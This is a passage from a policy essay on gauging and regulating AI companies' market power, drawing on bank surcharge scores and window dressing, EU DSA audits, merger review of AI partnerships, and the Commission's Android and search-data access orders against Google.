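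*Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?* (Pliszka and Schlam, 2025) looked at changes within a year and found a much clearer effect: at year-end, G-SIBs cut the exposures that count towards their scores by roughly twice as much as other banks, then reverse the cuts early in the new year. This pattern, which bankers and regulators call "window dressing", is strongest among banks that are near a threshold or have a high surcharge.

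Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, blame the surcharge rules for about half of the year-end fall in privately traded derivatives, or 3% to 5% of worldwide activity each year. Their brief summarises a Basel Committee working paper, *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (2024), which used a difference-in-differences design. This compares the change in one group with the change over the same period in a group that the rule affects less or not at all, which matters here because many banks shrink in December for other reasons. Better Markets cites the working paper's estimate that G-SIBs lower their scores by 11 points on average at year-end. That is about a ninth of a band, which would matter only to a bank already close to the edge of its band.

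The largest American banks dispute that they do this systematically. *GSIB scores and window dressing*, a reply from their trade group, the Financial Services Forum, examines American data from 2018 to 2023 and finds no clear and compelling case that they do. It points to economic forces that may affect all banks. The studies with comparison groups are more persuasive because they try to separate those forces from the surcharge. JPMorgan's chief executive also weakened the banks' case in 2026 by telling investors that the bank would use its "brainpower" to reduce the surcharge, "which is usually called arbitrage", in remarks quoted by Better Markets.

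These findings are compatible with those of Migueis and Peirce, who compared one year-end with the next and so couldn't detect a bank that sold the same share of an asset every December. If a bank has $100 billion of an asset that grows by 5% a year, and it sells a tenth every December and buys it back in January, it reports $90 billion one year and $94.5 billion the next. Its reported growth is 5%, the same as if it had sold nothing. If a bank sold a larger share in some years than in others, its reported growth would change, but only about 36 of their bank-years were close to a higher band, and a small effect would be easy to miss in so few.

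Banks most likely change the number on the day it is measured and leave the business much as it was. An AI company could adjust some indicators as easily as banks adjust derivatives. It could start a large rental contract on 2 January instead of 30 December or place machines in a joint venture. Meta's cap on Marketplace listings shows how quickly a platform can shrink its count of business users. A finished data center is harder to hide for a week, which is another reason to prefer physical capacity as an indicator.

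### Repairing the American bank score

In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed fixes to the second American method. They are useful for scoring AI power because most of the faults they address would appear in any score that regulators left unchanged for ten years.

One fault is that the score rises with inflation and ordinary economic growth. The Federal Reserve derived the method's fixed coefficients from global totals for 2012 and 2013 and has not updated them since. From the end of 2019 to the end of 2024, the combined scores of the eight American G-SIBs rose by 18% under this method and fell by 3% under the method that uses shares. The Federal Reserve would divide most of the coefficients by 1.2 to remove this gap. It would then lower them every year in line with the American economy's three-year average growth, including inflation. If that average were negative, it would leave the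 coefficients unchanged so that a recession wouldn't raise surcharges.

Another repair addresses window dressing. Banks would report the average of daily values for four indicators that they can easily manage, including privately traded derivatives and trading securities, and the average of monthly values for five others, including assets that are hard to value. Currently, a bank that cuts its derivatives by 10% for the last four working days of the year lowers that indicator by 10%. With a daily average over about 250 working days, the same cut would lower it by 0.16%.

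The Federal Reserve would also narrow the bands from 100 points to 20, because it has seen banks' scores cluster just below the upper limits, especially at year-end. Today, a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets needs another $5 billion in capital when its score rises from 229 to 230, because its surcharge rises from 1.0% to 1.5%. Under the proposal, the surcharge would rise from 1.2% to 1.3%, and the bank would need another $1 billion. The bank would gain less by staying just below the line, and an error of a few points in its score would do less harm.

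The argument over the proposal is mostly about the factor of 1.2. In *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, written for the Financial Services Forum, Campbell, Flowers and colleagues say that the cut is far too small. The American economy has grown by 91% in dollar terms since the end of 2012, so they would reduce the coefficients to match. They calculate that the average American surcharge, now 2.7%, would fall to 2.3% under the proposal and to 1.7% with their full adjustment. The international method alone would give 1.4%.

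Better Markets opposes any one-time cut and questions the source of the 1.2 figure, which the proposal presents as the observed gap between the two methods since 2019. Michelle Bowman told Congress in June 2026 that starting from 2019 was a "compromise" to win support on the Federal Reserve's board, because going back to 2015 would have lowered capital requirements further than some members wanted. Her account shows that part of the supposedly mechanical score depends on how much capital the board thinks banks should hold, and data on banks' activities can't settle which year to start from.

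Better Markets accepts yearly indexing in principle but would cap it at 2%. Without that cap, it argues, a bank could grow with a booming economy and see no increase in its score, although risks tend to build up in booms and Congress told regulators to seek capital requirements that rise during them. It supports the averages and narrower bands but wants daily averages for nearly every balance-sheet indicator and bands of 10 points. It notes that the Federal Reserve's own economists documented the year-end falls in January 2020, six years before the proposal. The Basel Committee consulted on a similar change to the international method in March 2024 and, according to Better Markets, had not acted on it by June 2026.

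The repairs were still not in force in early December 2026, when EconoTimes reported that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise the surcharge rules. An AI score would need updating much sooner. If computing capacity doubled every year, a threshold fixed at four times a typical company's current capacity would apply to the typical company after two years. Raising the threshold in line with the industry's total capacity would hide the industry's overall growth, as a score based on shares does. Indexing it to the size of the economy, as the Federal Reserve proposes for its surcharge, would work better, because it would correct for inflation and ordinary growth while still showing whether the AI industry was growing faster than the rest of the economy.

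### What a rough score could support

A regulator could deal with uncertain weights by calculating each score across a reasonable range of them. If the weight on computing capacity varies from 30% to 70% for the same two firms, Firm A scores between 20.5 and 34.5 and Firm B between 25.5 and 39.5, so whether either crosses the threshold of 30 depends on the weight chosen. A third firm, Firm C, that holds the remaining 40% of both computing capacity and users would score 40 with any weights, and only a serious error in the data could bring its score below 30.

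Disclosure and audits should apply to any company that crosses the threshold under at least one reasonable set of weights. All three firms would then have to report. A company included by mistake would have some extra paperwork, and the reports would provide the information on rented machines and dependent customers needed for a better score. A few simple indicators could trigger this tier automatically now, without a full index.

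Regulators could also use a rough score to decide which companies must submit their plans for review, provided they don't use it to decide the outcome. American merger control already works somewhat like this. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index adds up the squares of the market shares of all companies in a market. Under guidelines from 2023, agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it would raise the index by more than 100 points, to a level above 1,800. The companies can still show that the merger is harmless. The index is crude, but it saves the agencies from examining every merger in equal depth.

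A total score isn't enough to choose an access duty. Firm A might have to rent machines to rivals on fair terms, while Firm B might have to let its users move their data to another assistant. This difference doesn't show in their scores, which are 34.5 and 32.5 under the weights that put each over the threshold. A score like Firm C's, which stays high whatever the weights, could justify a rebuttable presumption that some duty is necessary. The regulator would still have to look at the separate indicators and at who depends on the company before choosing the duty.

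Regulators would need evidence of what a company can make others do before limiting its growth or forcing it to separate parts of its business, and no current score provides that evidence. At most, a rule could require a regulator to open an investigation and publish its findings by a fixed date if a company's score stayed high for several years. Officials would then have less room to delay, and no company would lose part of its business because of a disputed set of weights.

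## Do disclosure, audits and mandatory review do enough?

Regulators can apply the two lowest tiers on weak evidence because applying them needlessly costs little. Suppose a needless reporting duty wastes $10 million (F), while overlooking a harmful company costs the public $1 billion (W). The formula F ÷ (F + W), which required 91% certainty before a ban, then requires only about 1%. Regulators can also cancel a reporting duty easily, and the company's reports give them data they need to apply higher tiers.

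These are good reasons to let a number trigger disclosure automatically, but they don't show whether disclosure restrains a powerful company. The best evidence on that question comes from the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA).

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

The DSA is the companion law to the DMA, but it covers illegal content and other risks to the public rather than competition. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine". It was the first AI chatbot in this class, according to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI had declared that ChatGPT's search function averaged 159.1 million monthly users in the six months to March 2026.

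This trigger is nearly automatic. The Commission has to designate a service that reaches the threshold. The company can dispute the count, but it can't argue, as it could under the DMA, that it lacks power despite its size. Exit is nearly as automatic, since a service leaves the class after a year below the threshold. The Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, a pornographic video site, in May 2025, and the extra duties lapsed four months later. One weakness is that the companies count their own users. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) points out that the Commission publishes the companies' figures without endorsing their methods.

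The designation was still slow, coming ten months after OpenAI reported 120.4 million search users in October 2025, far above the threshold. The Commission had to decide what kind of service a chatbot is as well as how many people use it, and it settled on a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine.

OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. Its main new duties are to:

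- assess every year how ChatGPT could spread illegal content or harm minors, users' health, fundamental rights, elections or public security, and reduce the risks it finds;
- pay for a yearly independent audit;
- give vetted researchers access to internal data, and let other researchers collect what is publicly accessible;
- publish a searchable record of the advertisements it shows.

The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide revenue.

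Most ChatGPT conversations may fall outside these duties, according to Politico reporting cited by Stan (2026) in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*. The DSA should apply when a user asks for the names of the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply if the user then discusses whom to vote for. The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform, but platforms have some protection from liability for what their users post, and Stan argues that the label would have implied that a model's answers are someone else's content. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, would treat ChatGPT as both.

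Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, suggest that the required risk assessment could cover more than ChatGPT's search function. A company must assess risks from its service and from "related systems", and the chat function could count as one. Even if it doesn't, they argue, OpenAI has to examine how the underlying model selects and ranks information, because that affects the search results. This broader reading seems more workable, because the same model writes both search and chat answers and an auditor could hardly examine one without learning about the other.

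On either reading, the DSA covers only part of OpenAI's power. The risks OpenAI must assess include effects on elections and on the variety of news media, which both concern political power. They do not include its contracts for computing capacity or the reliance of other businesses on its models for their products. A regulator considering stronger interventions would mainly get a user count from the designation.

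### Thresholds for models and developers

AI-specific laws use other triggers. The RAISE Act, New York's counterpart to California's Senate Bill 53, originally defined large developers by computing power. Amendments signed in March 2026 replaced that test with California's revenue threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

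| Law | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents |
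| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same two thresholds | Publish safety protocols, report serious incidents |

The European trigger is a rebuttable presumption of systemic risk. A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission that its model has crossed or will cross the threshold, and it can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The triggers in California and New York are simpler, but both states expect to adjust the details. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend updates, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York gave its Department of Financial Services broad powers to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

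None of these thresholds measures concentration. Under SB 53, ten developers that each had a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $600 million in revenue would all have the same duties. If one of them bought the other nine, it would have $6 billion in revenue and no competitors, but its duties would stay the same. The American laws would also impose only light duties on an independent laboratory that had raised billions of dollars from investors but sold almost nothing.

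One provision of the AI Act comes closer to measuring power. The Commission can designate a model below the computing threshold based on criteria that include the model's reach. The law presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A regulator could build on that figure, but for now it only helps decide whether a model needs safety testing.

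### What auditors found on the platforms

The usefulness of a disclosure tier depends on the quality of the disclosures. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined the first 19 DSA audits, published in late 2024. Only Wikipedia met all its requirements (77), while Booking.com met 33 of 80. Zalando's auditors applied the fashion retailer's own counting methods to its internal data and got different numbers from those it had published. Booking.com had misreported how many orders about illegal or unsafe products it received from national authorities. LinkedIn had no documented list of the systems behind its report, so its auditors could not check the report at all.

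Outsiders could not have found these errors, which is a strong argument for adding audits to any reporting duty. The companies made them in reports that the law required, despite the risk of large fines for mistakes. They would have at least as much reason to be careless, or even dishonest, with figures that could lead to an access duty or a forced sale.

In the second round of audits, a year later, negative opinions fell from 11% of the total to 6%, according to KPMG (2026), which audits some of the platforms itself. KPMG's first-year figure matches Zornetta's table if "partly compliant" counts as negative. The table's 39 findings of non-compliance and 93 of partial compliance together make up 11% of its 1,195 verdicts.

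It is harder to know what caused the fall. Some companies probably fixed what their auditors had criticised. But the second round also covered four more services, and a company can turn a negative opinion into a positive one by improving its documentation. There is also no comparison group of large platforms without audits.

The audits relied heavily on documentation. The DSA requires companies to assess and reduce risks to society but doesn't define how much risk is acceptable. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found that auditors mostly checked whether a company had a formal process and had linked each risk to some countermeasure. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, found that auditors' tests of the recommendation and advertising systems of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok used inconsistent methods and had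 little technical depth. They trace these weaknesses to financial auditing, where a control that works today will normally work tomorrow. A recommendation system changes with each user, and its explanations can be wrong. They cite a study in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors simulate users and record what the system does. An auditor of ChatGPT could run thousands of scripted conversations about an election, from accounts with different ages, languages and histories, and compare the answers. This would test the product directly instead of reviewing the company's paperwork, and the auditor would depend less on the company's cooperation.

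### Auditors who hold back

A company chooses and pays its own DSA auditor, so it can replace one that gives a negative opinion. The first auditor of X (formerly Twitter), FTI Consulting, was the only one to give negative opinions on a company's management of risks to society. According to Albert, X declined to follow the recommendations and then hired another firm, BDO. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold their opinion, in many cases, on any duty that the Commission is already investigating, and BDO did so in its audit of X.

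The industry argues, correctly, that the Commission may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen. But as a result, auditors give no opinion where the suspicion of wrongdoing is strongest. For example, the first auditor of the marketplace AliExpress gave no opinion on whether the company properly assessed and reduced risks, because the Commission was investigating. In July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to do either (European Commission, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). AliExpress plans to appeal.

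Even a tough auditor can miss a breach. FTI concluded that X met its duty to give researchers access to public data. The Commission disagreed, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for breaching that duty.

The Commission's case against Temu, another marketplace, relied on evidence from outside the company. Temu's risk assessment had used general information about online shopping rather than evidence about its own service. An independent testing organisation bought products on Temu for the Commission. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or parts a child could choke on. The Commission also used data from customs and market inspectors, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). Temu's risk assessment was still useful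 because the Commission could compare it with the test results and show how badly the company had underestimated the problem.

The fine came two years after Temu's designation. It was the second under the DSA, and the one against AliExpress was the third, so it is too early to tell whether fines change how platforms assess risk. Some conduct has visibly changed. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* describes, for example, TikTok's binding commitments to label advertisements more clearly and publish a better record of them. TikTok made these commitments to settle a Commission investigation, and the threat of a fine probably influenced it more than any audit did.

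Progress is least apparent on political influence. The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD) and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe compared companies' 2024 and 2025 risk reports and found "no meaningful evolution" in how the companies handled threats to public debate and elections, according to EPD's *The Digital Services Act*. Both are campaign groups, and the companies had only a year to respond to criticism of their first reports. Still, market-share figures are less likely to capture political influence than any other form of power, so a ladder of interventions would depend on disclosure to reveal it.

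Outside researchers could eventually do some of this work. PPC Land reports that Germany's regulator had received eight applications for access to internal data by the end of 2025, and that the applicants withdrew six. The formal route had opened only that October, so these numbers mostly reflect a slow start.

### Reviewing deals before they close

Mandatory review lets an authority object before a company acts, while disclosure informs it of what the company has already done. Merger control is the most developed form of mandatory review. In 2026 American law generally requires companies to notify the antitrust agencies of a deal worth more than $133.9 million and then wait 30 days before completing it. The agencies can ask for more information, which extends the wait, and can go to court to block the deal. Under the main EU test, which is based on turnover rather than deal value, companies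 must notify a merger if their combined worldwide turnover exceeds €5 billion and at least two of them each have more than €250 million in turnover in the EU.

In both systems the threshold determines only whether a review takes place, so a badly drawn one delays a harmless company by a few weeks at most. But a threshold based on turnover misses young AI companies, which may be worth billions before they sell much. A company can also often get what it wants from a rival without a merger.

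Mandatory merger review in the US covers purchases of voting shares or assets. It doesn't cover hiring a company's engineers, and it usually doesn't cover a non-exclusive licence to use the company's models. Non-voting shares are also excluded, as are convertible loans until they convert into voting shares. EU merger review covers deals that bring a lasting change of control, so a minority stake combined with a long cloud contract may fall outside it. Several of the best-known AI deals have tested these limits.

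| Deal | What the larger company got | How authorities responded |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI, from 2019 | A share of profits and a very large cloud customer | After 15 months, Britain's CMA decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but not control |
| Amazon and Anthropic, from 2023 | A minority stake and a very large cloud customer | The CMA had no jurisdiction, because Anthropic did too little business in Britain |
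| Microsoft and Inflection, 2024 | Most of the staff and a licence to the models | The CMA treated it as a merger and cleared it; the European Commission also saw a merger but had no jurisdiction |

Some of these deals were probably good for competition, at least at first. But only the Inflection deal got a ruling on its merits, and only in Britain. Such deals have also become much larger. In December 2025 Nvidia reportedly agreed to pay about $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, a designer of AI chips, and hired its founder.

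The DMA closes part of the gap by requiring gatekeepers to report planned acquisitions, even those below the usual merger thresholds. But this duty uses the same definition of a merger as EU merger law, so neither covers an investment that doesn't give the investor control. The duty also doesn't apply to companies that aren't gatekeepers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia.

A report under the DMA does not start a review either. National authorities can ask the Commission to examine a small deal, but since a Court of Justice ruling in September 2024 they can do this only if their own law allows them to review it. Italian law allowed this when Nvidia bought Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software helps customers share AI chips efficiently. The Commission took the case at Italy's request and cleared the purchase in December 2024.

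Authorities can learn a great deal about partnerships when they can compel companies to disclose the terms. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their deals. A year later, its staff reported that the contracts committed the AI laboratories to spend much of the money invested in them on the investors' cloud services. A rule could require companies above a disclosure threshold to report such terms routinely, along with large licences and group hires, and the authority could then choose which deals to review. The rule would need a minimum deal value, because a large AI company signs thousands of ordinary supply contracts.

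Some evidence suggests that requiring companies to report deals changes which deals they attempt. In 2001 the United States raised its threshold for reporting mergers from $15 million to $50 million. The economist Thomas Wollmann compared deals that had become exempt with larger ones that companies still had to report. Investigations of the exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors in that group rose sharply. Wollmann's study suggests that review had been deterring some of these mergers even though the agencies challenged very few, but it doesn't show that all of them were harmful. A reporting duty that applied only to purchases would probably lose much of this effect, because an AI company with good lawyers can change the form of a deal.

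## Do access, interoperability and common-carrier duties work?

Disclosure and review leave a company's position much as it was. An access duty is the first tier that changes what others can do, because it gives them something the company would rather keep for itself. The term covers three different obligations:

- A duty to share an input makes the company supply something rivals need for their own products, such as data or computing capacity.
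- An interoperability duty makes its systems work with theirs, so that a rival's assistant can, for example, respond to a voice command on the company's phones.
- A common-carrier duty makes it serve every customer on equal terms, including customers it competes with.

Companies can undermine access duties by sharing data that is too old to use, interoperability duties by building a connection that needs six extra taps, and common-carrier duties by telling a competitor that they have no capacity left.

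Ordinary EU competition law makes it hard to force a dominant company to share something it built for itself. Since a 1998 judgment about newspaper delivery, authorities have normally had to show that rivals can't do without it. The Court of Justice relaxed this requirement for platforms in February 2025. Google had refused to let an Italian electric-car app work with Android Auto, and the court held that such a refusal can be unlawful even if the app could survive without access, because Google had built the platform for other companies' apps too. The DMA imposes its access duties without either test.

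### Common carriage, from ferries to data centers

Common carriage is the oldest of these duties. English judges long held that innkeepers, ferrymen and carriers who served the public had to take anyone who could pay, unless they were full or had another good reason to refuse. American lawmakers later applied the idea to railroads, which had been giving secret rebates to favoured shippers. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required reasonable rates and banned undue preferences.

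In 1976 a federal appeals court in Washington reduced the American test for a common carrier to two requirements. The company must offer its service to everybody, rather than decide case by case whether and on what terms to deal, and its customers must choose the content it carries. Market power is not part of the test, so a monopolist that negotiates every contract may not be a common carrier, even though a village taxi can be.

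An older justification better suits a system that matches intervention to measured levels of power. In 1877 the US Supreme Court let Illinois cap the prices of Chicago's grain elevators, which stored grain on its way east. Nine firms controlled the city's 14 elevators and agreed on prices every year. The court reasoned that the public had an interest in a business it could hardly avoid using, so the public could regulate it.

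Cloud computing passes much of the 1976 test. The large providers publish price lists, open an account for almost anyone with a credit card, and run whatever program the customer brings. But they negotiate individually over the huge clusters of chips that AI laboratories need, which looks more like private carriage. A duty to serve everyone would also help little when the machines are full. Railroads had the same problem with coal cars, and in 1910 the Supreme Court upheld federal regulation of how they divided scarce cars among mines. A regulator could set similar rules for chips, though it would have to decide which customers' training runs could be delayed.

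Common-carrier duties are harder to apply to model providers, because a model generates its own answers instead of carrying someone else's. Providers also have good reasons to refuse some customers and requests, but they sometimes refuse for commercial reasons. In June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy, less than a week's notice before cutting most of its direct access to Claude models. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity. A common carrier could refuse service because it lacked capacity, but not to avoid supplying a competitor.

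Full common carriage therefore seems reasonable for renting out computers but poorly suited to selling a model's answers. A narrower rule would suit models better. It would require providers to publish their terms, forbid them to refuse or downgrade customers for being competitors, and make them give reasons for any refusal on safety grounds. Either rule should come from a legislature, because an agency's rules may not last. The US Federal Communications Commission imposed common-carrier rules on internet providers in 2015, dropped them in 2017 and restored them in 2024. An appeals court struck them down in January 2025 because it read the underlying statute differently.

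### Opening Android to rival assistants

Europe has gone further with interoperability. About 60% of its mobile users have an Android phone, and they can install rival assistants. But Google's own assistant, Gemini, has been almost the only one able to wake at a voice command, follow what the user is doing and operate other apps. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open 11 Android features to competing AI services. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* sorts these features into four groups.

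| What the assistant needs to do | Features Google must open | Does the rival need certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A long press on the home button; a spoken wake word, even with the screen off | No |
| Understand the situation | Data that apps store on the phone; suggestions based on what the user is doing; live input from the microphone, camera and screen | Yes, except for live input |
| Act | Tasks that other apps offer; operating an app in a background window; changing phone settings | Yes |
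| Run | Google's AI models on the phone; the rival's own models on the phone; running in the background | No |

Suppose a user asks an assistant to order the usual dinner. The assistant has to hear the request, find out what "usual" means, open the delivery app and press the right buttons while the user reads the news. A rival that lacks any one of these abilities can't do the job, so the access order covers all of them.

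Google has to provide all this free of charge, including on other manufacturers' phones, and make it work as well for rivals as it does for Gemini. If Google adds a function to one of the 11 features, it must give rivals access at the same time as its own services. Users still decide which assistants get access to what. The deadline is 1 August 2027, except that Google has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

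The certification scheme is the weak point. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) observes that the five restricted features are almost exactly the ones most valuable to a competing assistant. Google must publish draft certification terms by 1 February 2027 and final ones by 1 May, and each application should take no more than four weeks. Independent bodies can certify assistants too, but Google approves those bodies and appoints the one that hears appeals. Assistants must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is much harder to check than whether a wake word works. Google can also suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious and immediate harm to users.

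The Commission had been stricter with Apple. It said in its March 2025 instructions on connecting other makers' devices to the iPhone that a gatekeeper could not have discretion over who benefits. Some change of approach was probably right, because an assistant that can press buttons in a banking app is more dangerous than a pair of headphones. But Google has an interest in failing its competitors on the tests, and an independent body could have run them instead.

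### The search data that almost nobody bought

The other order of 16 July concerns a shared input, search data. Search engines use clicks to improve their rankings. If people skip the first result and click on the fourth, for example, the engine can move the fourth one up. Google has had more than 90% of the European search market for decades, so it collects far more of this data than any other search engine. Since March 2024 the DMA has required Google to share data on queries, rankings, clicks and views with other search engines, on fair terms and with users' personal data anonymised.

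Google offered a dataset one day before the duty took effect. It had about 30 billion rows a quarter, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*. But it included a search only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. Rivals mainly need help with unusual searches, and by Google's count 15% of each day's searches are entirely new.

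The data was also stale. Google released it once a quarter, with a lag of another quarter, so the searches were 4.5 months old on average when they came out. A rival would have seen searches from mid-February only at the end of June.

| | Google's earlier offer | The order of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Searches included | Identical text from at least 30 signed-in users | Searches without rare words or unusual length |
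| Delay | 4.5 months on average | At least 7 days, and otherwise as close to Google's own internal delay as technically feasible |
| Finest location | Country | A region, typically of 150,000 to 800,000 people |
| AI chatbots | Excluded | Eligible if they offer search |
| Basis of the price | The data's value | The cost of sharing it, plus a capped return |
| Maximum length of access | 3 years | 5 years for each recipient |

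The new rule on which searches to include matters most. Perhaps fewer than 30 people have ever typed the exact search "vegan ramen ghent open monday", so Google's old rule would have removed it. The new method deletes a search only if it contains a word that fewer than 50 people used in the past year, according to PPC Land. Every word in this example is common, so the new method would normally keep the search.

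The price rule is also a large change. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* on search data lets Google recover the extra cost of preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a return on the extra capital no higher than its average cost of capital. If those costs were €10 million a year, the equipment cost €50 million and Alphabet's cost of capital was 8%, Google could charge recipients a combined total of up to about €14 million a year. Google can add a margin in exceptional cases, such as when the recipient is as large as a gatekeeper, but never for small and medium-sized firms.

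A recipient needs at least 50,000 monthly search users in the EU. It must also have offered search there for two years or, if it is younger, have raised more than €50 million. It may use the data to improve its search service, including the part of a chatbot that looks things up on the web. It may not train general-purpose AI models on the data, use it for advertising, or systematically copy Google's results.

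Google said it would provide licence agreements from 17 September 2026 and samples from 16 November. The Commission's deadline for final prices and the first data sharing is January 2027, 34 months after the duty took effect. The Commission spent about two years of that time in talks with Google over the unsuccessful dataset, and the formal proceedings that produced a detailed specification took less than six months.

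### The American search case

In the United States, a court imposed the same kind of duty. The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in 2020 over the deals that made it the default search engine on iPhones and in the Firefox browser. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising. In September 2025 he declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he ordered it to share parts of its search index and data on how users interact with results, though not its advertising data.

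He also ordered syndication, which requires Google to sell its search results to qualified competitors for display to their own users. A new search engine could use Google's results for difficult queries while it builds its own technology. The European order does not require syndication. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026), a technology policy research centre, notes that the American and European data-sharing duties differ in scope, frequency and duration but raise similar privacy problems.

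Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the court to pause its data-sharing duties. Mehta refused in May, mainly because the harm was still hypothetical. He wrote that the licence terms, the privacy safeguards and the list of competitors were "far from established", as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*. Google can ask again once a competitor is ready to receive data, according to *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties* (Perlman, 2026).

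Both sides are appealing. Google wants the appeals court to throw out the monopoly ruling, arguing that it won by competing on merit (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). The enforcers want tougher remedies and object to Mehta's decision to let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026)). The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). Six years after the lawsuit began, they also still disagree about what Google has to do under Mehta's order. Google has complained to him that the enforcers' proposals for carrying out the order go beyond it.

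### WhatsApp and the rival chatbots

Regulators can move faster when a company takes away access that already exists. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms of the system businesses use to send WhatsApp messages. From 15 January 2026, companies whose main product was a general-purpose AI assistant could no longer use it, while Meta's own assistant stayed in the app. OpenAI said that more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp. Meta replied that chatbots strained a system built for shops and airlines to talk to their customers, and that people could still reach the chatbots through app stores and the web.

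Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had put its assistant into WhatsApp. In December 2025, before the ban took full effect, it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in Italy during the case. The European Commission opened a case that month for the rest of the European Economic Area. In March 2026 Meta offered to readmit rivals in Europe for a year, for a fee. In June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access, according to PPC Land (2026).

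Both authorities used interim measures, which are temporary orders under ordinary competition law. To impose them, the Commission has to show an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition, and it has rarely tried to do so. The Commission took about eight months from the change of terms, and the Italian authority took about two. The order was also simple to write because Meta only had to restore old terms that had worked. An authority that wants access nobody has had before, such as access to the Android features, has no earlier arrangement to restore.

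### Google's objections and the Commission's safeguards

On 29 September 2026 Google appealed both July orders. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* quotes Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director for competition, who warned of "irreversible harm to user privacy" because people use search for their most personal questions. An appeal alone doesn't suspend an EU decision, but The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reported that Google also asked the General Court to suspend the search-data order.

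| Google's objection | The Commission's safeguard | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The anonymisation is too weak | Google removes names of accounts, exact times and rare words; each record must fit at least 1,000 users with the same location, device type and language | A unique combination of common words can survive |
| Unfamiliar companies will hold the data | An audit before access, another within six months and then one every year; an isolated computer system; no linking with other data | Recipients could still break the rules before an auditor notices |
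| Users have not agreed to the sharing | The law requires anonymisation of the person who searched | People whose names others search for can still appear in the data |
| Outside apps will get dangerous powers over phones | User consent for every feature and certification for five of them | Users may consent without understanding, and Google has a large role in certification |

Google supported its privacy objection with a test in which its researchers said they had identified individual users in under two hours from data processed under the Commission's draft method. Damien Desfontaines, a privacy engineer paid to advise the Commission, replied that Google had ignored the contracts and audits, used more resources than a real recipient would, and mostly not checked whether its identifications were right. He had also once led a team of anonymisation consultants at Google. He acknowledged that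 some of Google's findings did show a problem, and said the Commission changed the method in response. It raised the minimum group from 50 users to 1,000, enlarged the regions and removed sponsored results.

The final method deals well with the best-known danger, which is that a long series of one person's searches can reveal who they are. Journalists identified people this way in 2006, after the internet company AOL released supposedly anonymous search logs. The new dataset links at most three consecutive searches. But Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* notes that contracts don't remove every risk of someone combining the data with other information. The privacy objection justifies audits and regular retesting, but it would justify stopping the sharing only if retests showed that recipients could identify many people in practice, in which case the Commission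 can reopen the order.

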